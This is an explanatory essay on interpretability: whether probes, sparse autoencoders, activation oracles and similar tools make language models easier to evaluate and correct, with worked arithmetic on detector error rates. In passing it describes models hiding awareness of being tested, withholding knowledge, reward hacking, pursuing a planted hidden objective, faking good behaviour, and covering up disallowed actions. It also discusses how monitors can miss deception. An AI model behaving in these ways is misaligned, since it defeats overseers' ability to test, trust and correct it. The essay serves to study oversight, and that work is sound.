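# Are AI models easier to evaluate and guide when their internal states can be read?

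## What it means to read a model's internal states

A language model is a computer program that continues text. In chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, a person types a question and the model produces a reply piece by piece. Evaluators, who may be people or AI agents, mostly test a model for faults by giving it questions and tasks and judging its replies. But whoever runs the model can also record the numbers it computes between question and reply. Interpretability researchers build tools that turn those numbers into something a person can use, such as a score, a label or a sentence. This work appeals to people partly because they expect a model to be easier to test and correct when they can read its internal states than when they can see only its replies.

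### From text to numbers and back

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of layer: attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") layers process the information at each position separately. After the last layer, a fixed table converts the list at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks the next token from those scores. The model adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation to pick the following one.

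Training sets a model's weights, which are numbers that stay the same whatever text the model processes. A large model has billions of them. The model also computes activations, which are lists of numbers, from each text it processes. An internal state is an activation at a given layer and token position.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) give a model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model continues with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. At the first layer, the internal state at each token holds little beyond that token's identity. The researchers read the model's internal states with the Jacobian lens, which ranks the words in the vocabulary by how strongly a state disposes the model to produce them, now or later. For roughly the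 first third of the layers, the lens generally returns noise. "Spider" appears in the intermediate layers, and in the last few layers the readings switch to the token that the model is about to output.

A word on a list might be a by-product that plays no part in the answer, so the researchers intervened. They exchanged the spider pattern in the internal states for the ant pattern, left everything else alone, and let the calculation run on. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this two-step kind, the same sort of swap brought the matching answer to the top in 70 percent of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. (The ant pattern might have smuggled in a little of "6" along with the ant. Against this, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the stack than swaps of the answer itself.)

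Without the lens, a researcher would have seen a long row of decimals for every token at every layer, with no indication of which ones related to spiders. Training rewards a model for its predictions and does not assign each concept its own number. According to Lindsey and colleagues, individual neurons typically do several seemingly unrelated jobs, probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A concept is therefore a pattern across many numbers, and each number is part of many patterns. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company behind Claude, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the workings of AI models are "not optimized in the slightest to be legible to humans". Anthropic's researchers had by then found more than 30 million concepts in one mid-sized model, and Amodei guessed that even a small model holds a billion or more.

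A small part of a pattern can affect a model's answer more than the rest does, so a reader can't simply look for the largest part. Gurnee and colleagues split the patterns for various concepts into a part that their lens can express in words, which made up about 6 or 7 percent of the variation, and a remainder. They told the model to think of an item from a category and name it, then swapped in a different item. Swapping the small part put the new item among the model's top five candidates in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder at equal strength.

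### Output, written reasoning and internal states

An evaluator can look at a model's output, which is the answer it gives or the action it takes. Many current models also write out reasoning that works towards the answer, called a chain of thought. In a September 2026 article, the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of a model asked for two numbers with sum 10 and product 21. The model first writes down 5 and 5, notes that their product is 25, and then moves on to 3 and 7. The model's internal states underlie both its output and its written reasoning.

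The terms are easy to confuse, because OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses "internal reasoning" for the reasoning a model writes out. A chain of thought is text, made of the same kind of tokens as the answer, so anyone who has it can read it without special tools. It may also leave out much of what the model computes.

Asking a model about its internal states is no substitute for reading them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a model that correctly adds 36 and 59. Asked how it got 95, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, but its internal states show one path estimating the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two then combine. The model gave its description in response to a follow-up question, so it is weaker evidence than reasoning written on the way to an answer.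 In reasoning of that stronger kind, on a problem that required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote as if it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one in its internal states. Their instrument captures only a fraction of what a model computes, so failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) cautions more generally that models may make up statements about their own states, having learned from human text how such statements sound.

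A model can also withhold what it has computed. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that declined to tell a user their gender. As it refused, instruments detected strong signals for "female" in its internal states.

Written reasoning is still valuable because of how these models work. When a model computes a single token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A late layer's result can reach the first layer only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back in. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers can hold therefore has to pass through text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how long a calculation can run without passing through text. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations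 between one readable point and the next, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing as the model. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the paper's upper limits range from 4,490 steps in the smallest version analysed to 11,662 in the largest. Nobody knows how much of that depth a model uses, but working out how many legs a spider has clearly fits within it.

Some designs let a model do more reasoning without writing it down. In September 2026 Fortune (2026) covered reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra sends its internal states through some layers more than once, and the worry that more of its reasoning would therefore go unwritten. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied in a statement quoted by Raschka that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a much older model. His reply addresses the worry about architecture better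 than the worry about written reasoning. A few days later Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring written reasoning was "progressively diminishing", in part because models had become much more capable without writing any reasoning at all. Evaluators who want to see the steps a model doesn't write down have to look for them in its internal states.

### Legible to whom, and with what

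Legibility is the degree to which a given evaluator, with given instruments, can read from a model's internal states what matters about its behaviour. It depends on the evaluator and the instruments as well as the model, just as a letter in Finnish is legible only to people who can read Finnish. As a practical test, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest counting part of a calculation as interpretable if a person can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information in that part alone.

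How much of a model's internal state evaluators can read depends on their access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query a model and examine its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning, but not its internals. White-box access adds the activations and the gradients, which measure how the output would shift if a given number inside the model changed slightly. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) also includes the weights. Grey-box access gives a partial view. Most outside evaluators have black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). In the spider example, Anthropic's researchers could read the model's internal states, while a customer saw only the answer, 8. Access to written reasoning can differ too. OpenAI's staff study its models' full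 reasoning, which the company has hidden from users since its first reasoning model.

Tools for reading internal states differ in what they produce. A probe is a small classifier that detects a single property from internal states. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an internal state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's internal states. A natural language autoencoder pairs a model that describes an internal state in words with a second model that rebuilds the state from the description (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Steering, as in the spider-for-ant swap, changes a model's behaviour by adding to or removing from its internal states while it runs.

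Reading a model's internal states can reveal information that its answers don't. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) examines whether a small model registers that it is being tested. The model's own answers scored 50.8 percent, no better than chance. A probe on its internal states scored 0.873 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

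Full access to a model's weights can still leave an evaluator with only a partial understanding of what the model does, as Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) found in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They studied weights, not activations, but the lesson carries over. They trained small networks to play new games and gave GPT-6 Astra only the raw weights, about 17,000 numbers. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra recovered the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, identified the grid of holes in 3 of 10 runs. A person can see the holes in a simple heatmap of the same weights. Neither Astra nor the heatmap revealed how the player whacks a mole. The researchers also gave Astra the weights of two small language models, one clean and one poisoned throughout training so that a trigger word made it write gibberish. Astra identified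 the poisoned model in all 10 runs but never found the trigger.

Results vary even when one team uses one instrument on one model. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method for tracing steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Instruments also have built-in limits. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the Jacobian lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. Calling a model "legible" therefore tells readers little unless the claim specifies who is reading the model, with what instrument, and to answer which question.

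### Three claims that need separate tests

People who argue for legible models often make several claims at once. Amodei compares the long-run hope to medicine, in which a doctor uses an MRI scan to find a disease, prescribes a drug, and scans again to follow the treatment. But reading a model's internal states can reveal a problem without providing a way to fix it, and some fixes work on models whose internal states nobody has read.

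The claim about evaluation is that an evaluator who can read a model's internal states finds more real faults, or raises fewer false alarms, than an equally skilled one who has only the model's outputs and written reasoning. Finding a fault by reading internal states adds nothing if a few well-chosen questions would have exposed it too.

The claim about correction is that knowing which internal states produce a fault helps people remove it more precisely than ordinary retraining would, and with less damage to the model's other behavior. The spider swap is encouraging because changing one step changed the answer accordingly. But it changed only one answer on one prompt, and swaps of that kind failed on three prompts in ten even in the models where they worked best. A developer who wants to stop a model from deceiving its users needs a change that also works in situations nobody has tried.

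Another claim is that the gain justifies what developers give up for it. Keeping a model readable can mean giving up an efficient design, using computing power on tools for reading it, or ruling out some kinds of training. OpenAI already accepts a limit on training for written reasoning. Pachocki writes that the company has tried not to supervise the reasoning itself, so that training gives a model no direct incentive to hide anything there. Readable models could be easier to evaluate and correct and still not be worth it, if ordinary testing would have caught more problems with the same money and effort.

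## The argument that readable models are easier to evaluate and guide

The case for legible models, both for finding faults and for fixing them, usually rests on an argument that its supporters leave partly unstated. In full, it has four premises:

1. Tests cover few of the inputs a model will meet, and the same behaviour in a test can have different causes.
2. A model's internal states carry information about those causes that its outputs leave out.
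3. Instruments recover some of this information, with error rates that evaluators know.
4. Knowing the cause of a fault shows people where to intervene.

If all four hold, an evaluator who reads internal states should find more faults than one who doesn't, and a developer should be able to fix them with less trial and error. Few researchers dispute that tests miss some faults. The disagreement is about how well tools for reading internal states find the faults that tests miss, and how much knowing a fault's cause helps developers fix it.

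Amodei makes the broadest argument, that many of the risks and worries about AI come from its opacity. Developers can't rule out harmful behaviour in a model whose workings they don't understand. They can add filters, but they learn of each new jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) only when somebody finds it. Lenders can't use such models for some mortgage decisions, because the law requires them to explain those decisions.

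An instrument good enough for the mortgage example could still be useless against jailbreaks. The lender needs a faithful account of one calculation. A developer trying to block every jailbreak, which Amodei thinks might become possible, would need to know about everything in the model that any prompt could trigger. Amodei also has a stake in this argument, since Anthropic invests in interpretability start-ups and hopes that explaining models' decisions will give it a commercial advantage. But he concedes that there is "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value".

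### What tests leave open

Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in a million. An evaluator who runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. If the fault appears in none of them, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that it occurs in fewer than about 3 conversations in 10,000. That limit applies only to conversations that resemble the tests. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day could stay within it and still produce the fault about 30,000 times a day.

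Good evaluators do better than this because they look for failures instead of sampling at random. But there are limits to what examples can establish. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) examines how many labelled examples it takes to certify that a trained network computes exactly the intended function. Some networks are easy to certify, but if a network has even slightly more capacity than its task requires, the number of examples can become exponentially large. This result concerns exact correctness, which nobody expects of a chatbot. Checking only that a model rarely goes wrong takes far fewer examples.

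Some situations are also too dangerous to test. For example, developers can't safely give an AI a real chance to escape human control to see whether it would turn it down. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". He proposes that developers first make sure an AI follows instructions in situations where it couldn't succeed in going rogue, and that it isn't faking its good behaviour there. They would then study how its behaviour carries over to new situations until they could predict what it would do in the dangerous ones. Finally, they would need to give it instructions that rule out going rogue in those dangerous situations.

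Carlsmith lists opacity as one of five things that make the problem worse. Reading internal states would probably help most with detecting faking, since an AI that fakes good behaviour produces the same outputs as one that means it. But he also stresses that developers could learn a lot from behaviour alone, by running experiments on a scale that becomes possible when AIs do much of the work. Someone can therefore accept the whole first premise and still conclude that the field needs better tests.

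One behaviour can have several causes. For example, a model might give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when they are framed in a harmful way. An evaluator testing for dangerous capabilities needs to know whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it, but can't tell from the answers alone.

A tester who already suspects that the framing of the questions is causing a model's bad answers might be able to check this without reading the model's internal states, by asking the questions again in a harmless framing. But when a model answers badly for a reason nobody has thought of, it isn't obvious what to ask next.

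Causes also matter because one cause can produce many behaviours. In an exercise at Anthropic, one team trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of pleasing reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned 52 behaviours that served this objective. Four other teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, then received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its root cause. Training away that one behaviour would leave a developer with 51 others to find, some of which they could predict if they knew the objective.

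### What internal states add

Whatever shaped an answer must have passed through the model's internal states, but the second premise also requires those states to carry information about the causes evaluators care about, such as the model's reasons for behaving well.

Reading a model's internal states can sometimes help people evaluate it. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't write this down. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere when the model believes it is being tested. The interpretability company Goodfire reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, which is getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal.

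Neither result solves the problem of coverage. An evaluator who reads internal states during 10,000 test conversations has still examined only those conversations. For example, a model might write sabotaged code whenever a prompt mentions a certain company. That tendency is in its weights, but if no test mentions the company, the model's internal states may look just like those of a sound model.

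Reading a model's internal states can help evaluators find a rare fault if its early stages are more common than the fault itself. For example, a model might consider cheating in one conversation in a hundred but cheat in only one in a million. In 10,000 test conversations, an evaluator who sees only the outputs will almost certainly see no cheating, while one who can detect when the model considers cheating will have about 100 chances to notice it. Researchers have to measure how often real faults have such early stages, and the answer probably differs from fault to fault.

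White-box access also lets evaluators search for rare faults without interpreting the model's internal states. They can use the gradients to calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a bad answer, instead of guessing at harmful prompts. They can also use the weights to retrain a copy of the model slightly and see whether this brings out an ability that its refusals had hidden. Both methods are good reasons to give auditors more than black-box access, but they don't support the claim that legible models are easier to evaluate, because they would work equally well on a model whose internal states no one could interpret.

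### How much a reading should change an evaluator's mind

Suppose one model in 100 has a certain serious fault, and an instrument catches 90 percent of faulty models and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound ones. Only about 15 percent of the flagged models would be faulty, though many people would guess that a flagged model is very likely faulty.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 models have a fault, and an instrument flags 90 of them. It also flags 5 percent of the 9,900 sound models, which is 495. Only 90 of the 585 flagged models are faulty, so a positive reading raises the probability of a fault from 1 percent to about 15 percent. Of the 9,415 models the instrument doesn't flag, 10 are faulty, so a negative reading lowers the probability to about 0.1 percent.

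The general rule, Bayes' theorem, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a fault start at 1 to 99. A positive reading multiplies them by the ratio of the two flagging rates, here 90 divided by 5, or 18. That makes the odds 18 to 99, which is again a probability of about 15 percent.

A 15 percent chance of a fault justifies examining a model more closely, but it is a weak reason to withdraw it. An evaluator who follows up only the flagged models examines 6 percent of all models, and that group includes 90 percent of the faulty ones. The same arithmetic applies to behavioural tests, which also miss faults and raise false alarms.

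A larger share of alarms are false when the instrument monitors conversations instead of whole models, because bad conversations are rarer than bad models. If 100 in a million conversations are bad, the same error rates produce 90 correct alarms and almost 50,000 false ones. Monitoring on that scale requires a false alarm rate far below 5 percent, or a second check that is easy to run.

All of this assumes that the evaluator knows the error rates. The table keeps the 1 percent starting point and varies them.

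| Faulty models flagged | Sound models flagged | Chance of a fault after a positive reading | Chance of a fault after a negative reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 48% | 0.10% |
| 90% | 5% | 15% | 0.11% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% | 0.13% |
| 50% | 5% | 9% | 0.53% |
| 10% | 5% | 2% | 0.95% |

The value of a positive reading depends heavily on how often the instrument flags sound models, while the value of a negative one depends mostly on how many faults it misses. In the bottom row, the instrument misses nine faults in ten, as it might if a model had learned to hide them. A negative reading then provides almost no reassurance, because it lowers the chance of a fault only from 1 percent to 0.95 percent.

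An evaluator who knows only that the instrument flags faulty models more often than sound ones can conclude that a positive reading makes a fault more likely, but not how much more likely. Measuring the rates requires models whose condition is already known, and researchers usually have to make these by planting faults. Suppose they test an instrument on 20 faulty and 20 sound models, and it flags 18 of the faulty ones and 1 of the sound ones. The observed rates are the same as in the example, but with so few models, the 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 68 to 99 percent for faults caught and from about 0.1 to 25 percent for false alarms. Depending on where the true rates lie in those ranges, the chance of a fault after a positive reading could be anywhere from 3 percent to nearly 90 percent.

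Larger samples would narrow the ranges, but they wouldn't show that planted faults resemble accidental ones. Deception is an especially difficult case, because researchers have few examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The evidence therefore supports the third premise's claim that instruments recover some information. Its claim that their error rates are known holds, at best, for the kinds of fault on which someone has measured them.

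### From reading a state to changing it

Carlsmith's category of "transparency tools" covers both understanding an AI's internal cognition and controlling it, but these are separate abilities. Researchers may be able to tell from an internal signal what a model is doing without being able to change its behavior by altering that signal.

Goodfire's signal only has to accompany reward hacking to be useful for detecting it. To correct the model by suppressing the signal, a developer would also have to know that the signal helps cause the cheating. If the signal were a by-product, suppressing it would disable the detector and leave the cheating in place.

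Experiments can settle whether a state has effects, as the spider-for-ant swap did, but equally readable states may differ in how much they change the model's behaviour. A post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) is, according to its title, about predicting which features will steer a model from their "downstream connections", meaning their links to later parts of the calculation. A researcher choosing where to intervene therefore needs to know what a feature feeds into as well as what it represents.

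Even an intervention with a strong effect may be too blunt to be useful. Amodei recalls Golden Gate Claude, a version of an Anthropic model in which researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model kept bringing up the bridge, even in unrelated conversations. The researchers could change the model's behaviour, but few developers would want to use this method on a customer's model. Each number in an internal state belongs to many patterns, so changing one pattern is liable to disturb others.

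Editing an internal state also affects only the current run. To correct a model permanently, a developer must repeat the edit on every run or change the weights that produce the state.

On the other hand, knowing a cause can help a developer who never changes the model's internal states directly. If readings suggest that a model cheats because it has concluded that a task is only a test, the developer can make the task more realistic. If the trouble comes from a batch of training data, they can remove the data and retrain the model. The fourth premise is therefore more plausible when "where to intervene" includes the training process. Developers can already retrain models without readings, but with them they would make fewer wrong guesses.

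### Whether a reading would persuade anyone

Suppose that an instrument does find something alarming. Somebody still has to delay a release or withdraw a model because of it, and that person may never have heard of a probe. In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that evidence from internal states alone is unlikely to be enough. (By "legible" he means evidence that outsiders can follow and find convincing, a different thing from a readable model.)

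Greenblatt imagines a well-tested instrument indicating that an AI's proposed action would have very bad consequences, and that this is unlikely to be an accident. If the people in charge couldn't see what was wrong with the action, even after an explanation, he doubts they would do anything drastic. He also doubts they would do so if a deception probe fired more often when researchers offered a model a fake opportunity to escape. He thinks evidence strong enough to justify drastic steps has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

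In his essay, Amodei regrets that nobody can "catch the models red-handed" in power-hungry or deceitful thoughts, and suggests that this may be one reason why the debate about such risks is so polarised. Greenblatt, by contrast, would expect the debate to continue even if somebody did catch one. The arithmetic supports Greenblatt when an instrument resembles the one in the example, because an alarm would have an 85 percent chance of being false.

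But his objection is about persuasion, and an evaluator can learn something from evidence that wouldn't convince a board of directors. Greenblatt himself describes several ways readings could still be useful. For example, a suspicious reading might lead researchers to a prompt on which the model does something obviously terrible, and the prompt would persuade people by itself. He warns that researchers mustn't search too hard, because with enough effort they might make any model look bad.

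Readings can also guide people who already trust them. A company's own staff might use them to supervise a model more closely, or the company might commit in advance to act if an instrument gives a certain result. People would then argue about whether to trust the instrument before anyone had a product to defend.

Greenblatt also suggests using detectors to develop better training methods, by trying a fix, checking the result with the detector and trying again. Developers could guide a model this way without knowing the cause of the fault, but they would need a very reliable detector. Suppose that a developer tries ten fixes, none of which works, and checks each with a detector that misses 10 percent of faults. If the misses are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one useless fix will look like a success. Greenblatt therefore wants detectors that are robust enough to withstand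 repeated use and cheap enough to make it practical.

A last use of readings is to help explain behaviour that has already been discovered. If an AI sabotages a piece of research, people will ask whether it meant to. Greenblatt expects readings to provide minor or moderate evidence for one interpretation over another, but not to settle the question on their own.

### From full understanding to partial readings

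Others doubt that tools for reading models' internal states will ever be reliable enough to support strong conclusions. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind helped found mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how models compute their answers. Introducing an interview with him in September 2025, the podcast host Robert Wiblin said that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead and saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking.

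Nanda's verdict weakens a popular argument for reading internal states. According to this argument, a sufficiently clever model could write whatever its evaluators wanted to see but would find it much harder to fake its internal states, so only these can show whether it is deceptive. Its proponents hold behavioural tests to a strict standard and assume that tools for reading internal states would meet it. But these tools capture only part of what a model computes, and proving that deception is absent is much harder than finding an instance of it. An evaluator who had accounted for 99 percent of a model's workings still could not rule out deception in the rest.

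Unreliable readings of a model's internal states can still improve an evaluation if they catch some of the faults that tests miss. They don't have to be better than the tests, as long as they tend to fail on different models. This supports the conclusion that evaluators find more faults when they have readings, but it doesn't support a guarantee that a model is safe.

Nanda (2025) announced in December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had changed its work along these lines, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to what he calls pragmatic interpretability. One reason he gave was that ambitious work, both his team's and other people's, had made less progress than they had hoped. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviours that now mattered, which involve large models acting in complex environments and reasoning at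 length. A more hopeful reason was that capable models had made it possible to study new questions experimentally.

The team now measures its progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for a larger goal and have checkable results. One task is to find the hidden goal of a model trained to have one. Another is to predict which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Nanda recommends starting with the simplest methods and developing new ones only when these fail. His simple methods include prompting and reading the chain of thought, as well as probing and steering, which use internal states. So the team gave up on explaining the whole model but kept the methods that answer narrow questions. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering had worked better than complex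 methods.

Anthropic described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey writes that the team had aimed to understand models fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year it had turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its applied work focuses on monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

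Lindsey's reasons come more from need than from disappointment. Lindsey worries, as does Pachocki, that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude and other AI systems have also carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. In such cases the behaviour is already documented, and reading the model's internal states helps to explain it, which is close to the supporting role Greenblatt had in mind. Lindsey's reasons explain why such readings are needed, but they are not evidence that the readings are accurate.

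Narrowing the aim makes the third premise easier to defend. Researchers can measure how often a probe for reward hacking is wrong, whereas nobody can say what a 5 percent error rate would mean for a complete explanation of a large model. However, a probe detects only the property it was built to detect. In April 2025, Amodei hoped for a scan that would pick up a wide range of problems, and he set Anthropic the goal of being able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Meeting that goal will require detecting some problems that nobody has thought to look for. Lindsey's team continues to do basic research on how models think and generalise alongside its applied work.

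## How the instruments work and how their readings are checked

An instrument that looks for one named property is fairly easy to check, because people can label examples of the property and count the instrument's mistakes. An instrument that describes whatever it finds might reveal a fault nobody has thought to look for, but there is no list of correct descriptions to compare its output with. Probes are the first kind of instrument, natural language autoencoders are the second, and sparse autoencoders and activation oracles fall between the two.

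### Probes

To build a probe for flattery, say, researchers collect texts in which a model flatters the user and texts in which it doesn't. They run each text through the model, save the internal state at a chosen layer and token position, and label it. A standard fitting procedure then finds a weight for each number in the state, plus a constant called the bias. (These weights belong to the probe. The model's own weights stay as they were.) The probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds everything up:

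score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the numbers in the internal state, w₁ to wₙ are the weights and b is the bias. If the score exceeds a threshold, often zero, the probe reports flattery.

Real internal states contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the weights are 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3, and the bias is −1. For the state (2, −1, 1), the score is 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.3 − 1 = 1.4, so the probe reports flattery. For the state (0.5, 2, 1), the score is 0.4 − 1 + 0.3 − 1 = −1.3, so the probe doesn't. A common formula, the logistic function, converts these scores into probabilities of 80 percent and 21 percent. If the researchers raised the threshold to 2, the probe would give fewer false alarms but also stop flagging the first state.

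Researchers check a probe on labelled examples that they didn't use to fit it. They often report the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. This figure doesn't depend on a threshold, but anyone who uses the probe has to pick one. Denamganaï (2026) warns in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that a monitor can rank examples well within each conversation even though no single threshold works for all conversations.

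A probe can also pass this check for the wrong reason. If the flattering texts were longer than the others, the probe may have learned to detect length. New examples from the same collection won't reveal this mistake, so researchers need to test the probe on short flattering texts and long blunt ones.

Probes can go out of date too. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) fitted probes to small models and then continued training the models. Within 1,500 training steps, the probes' performance had fallen nearly to chance. A simple conversion between the old and new states, fitted without labels, restored the probes in all nine cases, which shows that the models still held the information in a changed form. A developer who monitors a model during training therefore has to keep recalibrating the probes.

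### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder finds its own list of properties, and people name them afterwards.

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after converting it into an internal code. In a sparse autoencoder for a language model, the input is an internal state and the code is a list of strengths, one for each feature in a large dictionary. Each feature has a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the internal state. To rebuild the state, the network multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results:

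rebuilt state = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

The strengths f₁, f₂ and so on change from state to state, while the directions d₁, d₂ and so on stay fixed after training, as does the constant b. In a common version, training tries to make this quantity small:

loss = (squared distance between the original and rebuilt states) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The squared distance is the reconstruction term. The rest is the sparsity term, which raises the loss for every feature the network uses. It equals the total strength of those features multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose. Suppose λ is 0.01, and the network can rebuild a state in two ways. Three features with a total strength of 6 leave an error of 0.10, so the loss is 0.10 + 0.01 × 6 = 0.16. Forty features with a total strength of 20 leave an error of 0.05, but the loss is 0.05 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.25. Training favours the three features, which makes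 the rebuilt state a little less accurate but leaves a person with three features to interpret instead of forty.

As Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, this loss does not reward features for making sense to people. To label a feature, a person or a language model looks at the texts in which it is most active and writes down what they have in common. To test the label, someone who has only the label predicts where the feature will be active in other texts. The label passes if the predictions are good.

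A label can pass this test by describing something that merely appears alongside what the feature responds to. Suppose a feature responds to bridges, but all the bridges in the sample texts appear in travel writing. The label "travel writing about landmarks" would predict the feature's activity well on those texts but poorly on engineering reports about bridges.

A stronger check is to change the feature and watch the model's answer, as in the spider-for-ant swap. Lindsey and colleagues replaced a feature they had labelled "Texas" with one for California. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The features belong to an imitation of the calculations in the model's layers, made by a relative of the sparse autoencoder, but the new answer came from the original model. Šekrst and Geld accept this check as the best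 available standard but complain that it takes a great deal of human work for each prompt.

### Activation oracles

With an activation oracle, an evaluator can simply ask. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model under study and train a small set of added weights. The evaluator's question includes placeholder tokens. After the copy's second layer, the researchers add the internal state they want to read to the copy's own state at each placeholder:

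new state = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Here h is the copy's own state, v is the state under study, and the double bars denote a vector's length. The formula rescales v to the length of h so that states from different layers have a suitable strength. The copy then processes the rest of the question and writes an answer.

To train an oracle, researchers need questions with known answers. They get the answers from the text that produced the internal state, and the oracle doesn't see that text. For some examples, the researchers give an assistant a hidden instruction to adopt a certain personality. They save states from the conversation that follows and ask the oracle, "What is the assistant's tone?" They know the answer from the hidden instruction. Other examples are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive, made from seven existing collections of labelled text. In the rest, the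 oracle receives states from up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to produce the tokens that came just before or after them. These examples are easy to make because any text can be used. In all, the researchers used about a million examples.

Oracle training has since changed. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), 37.5 percent of the oracle's training examples are questions about the user, and another 37.5 percent involve predicting surrounding text. Most of the rest involve predicting the model's replies, and a few involve predicting the next step of the model's written reasoning.

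The obvious check is to ask the oracles kinds of questions that didn't appear in training. Karvonen and colleagues did this with seven further collections of labelled text. Their oracles beat untrained copies of the models, which did little better than chance. However, an oracle might have recovered part of the original text from the internal state and answered from that. This is called text inversion, and an evaluator learns nothing from it that they couldn't learn by reading the text.

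To rule out text inversion, the researchers trained models on invented biographies of 100 people. They gave a model only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for that person's favourite food. The answer was in the model's weights but not in the text. Oracles for open models were right about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for untrained copies, and the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35 percent. Oracles can therefore read more than the text, though not reliably. The open models themselves answered over 80 percent of such questions when asked directly, but the states given to the oracle may not have contained all of that knowledge.

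*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles did no better than chance, or only slightly better, on three tasks where text inversion couldn't help. In one, the oracle had to predict a model's answer to an arithmetic problem from internal states that preceded the answer, and it gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. Oracles' answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and when pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently gave made-up details.

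An oracle's answer can include ideas that came from the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of the question raised or lowered their scores by up to 10 percent. When they asked one oracle why a model had given a certain answer about bypassing electronic locks, it invented an explanation about memorable brand names. Karvonen and colleagues say that their oracles were not trained to express doubt, so they often answer when they should decline.

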